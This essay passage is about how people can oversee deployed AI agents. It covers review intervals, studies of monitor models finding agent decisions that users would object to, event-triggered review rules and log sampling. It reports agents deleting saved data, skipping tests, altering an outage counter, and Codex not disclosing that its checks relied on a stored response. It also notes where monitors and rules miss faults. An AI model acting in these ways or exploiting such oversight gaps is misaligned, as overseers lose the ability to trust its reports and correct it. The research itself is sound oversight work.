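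The prospect of a deferred reward influences a deployed agent only if training has made it care about rewards that arrive later, perhaps after the company has retired it.

### What can a reviewer find in the record?

The review-interval formula assumes that each review finds every visible fault. Sun, Yan and colleagues tested how well language models can find the decisions in an agent's work that a user ought to check, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). In one test, they took records of 100 real sessions between people and coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. A monitoring model then had to identify the decision the user objected to and point to the evidence for it.

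Eight models read the raw records. Their descriptions of the decision scored between 0.26 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1, for agreement with the correct answer. They cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that sorts the record before the monitor reads it. For each activity, it groups what the user asked for with what the agent did and reported. With this tool, the models cited the right evidence in 37% to 61% of sessions. Every model improved on that measure, though often by only a few points.

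In another experiment, researchers made five changes to each of 100 software projects. Each change contradicted the project's documentation, but the existing tests still passed. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1 for explaining what had changed, and the worst scored 0.16, even with the tool.

Taken together, three of the models cited the right evidence in 67% of sessions with the shortest third of records, but in 42% with the longest third. The tool raised the share for the longest third to 53%. Those records typically had about 86,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and a month of work on the booking system could produce far more.

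Every session in the first test contained a decision worth checking, so the scores don't measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary work. The scores are also for models, and a person reading a monitor's findings could do better or worse. In five further cases, the researchers added the tool to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one of them, the agent's checks of an outside service had passed only because they reused a stored response. With the tool, Codex disclosed that it hadn't tested the live connection, which it had failed to disclose without the tool. The five cases were chosen, so they show that the tool can help but not how often it will.

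Missed faults can shorten the best review interval. Suppose each review has an independent 50% chance of finding a visible fault. A fault then lasts $1.5T$ days on average instead of $0.5T$. With the original numbers, the best interval falls from 10 days to about 6, and the total cost rises from 40 a day to 69. This assumes a second review may catch what the first one missed. If the same monitor overlooks the same fault every time, more frequent reviews won't help catch it.

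### Reviewing a stream of small actions

Baum and colleagues raise a more basic objection to reviewing an agent's actions. In their example, an agent manages a researcher's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she has hardly delegated anything. She could look only at overall patterns, but then she may not notice a problem until the harm is done, and no single reply stands out as the point where she should have stepped in.

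They propose that the overseer do more of the work before the agent starts, by writing down rules, priorities and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The agent then works without interruption unless one of those conditions occurs. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and revises the rules. In the booking system, the agent might have to stop before it deletes data, turns off a backup or changes how the system counts outages.

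The proposal lets events trigger a review, since there is no natural review point. It also uses the overseer's attention sensibly, because people find it hard to stay vigilant while watching a process that rarely goes wrong. But she must foresee which events matter, and an agent that slowly stops testing its repairs may never trigger a review.

Zhu and Cai report that developers of agents that operate a computer have acknowledged reliability problems and the need for human oversight. But general advice to supervise an agent, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, doesn't specify how often to check it or what to check. Zhu and Cai also warn that having a button to take over doesn't prove that a person has effective control.

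The overseer could read the full log for a random sample of days to catch problems her rules don't cover. If the agent skips its tests on 5% of days, reading 20 days of logs gives her a 64% chance of finding at least one example. Sampling works much less well for a single harmful action. If the agent alters the outage counter on one day out of 250, the same sample has only an 8% chance of including that day. Requiring approval for any change to the counter would work better.
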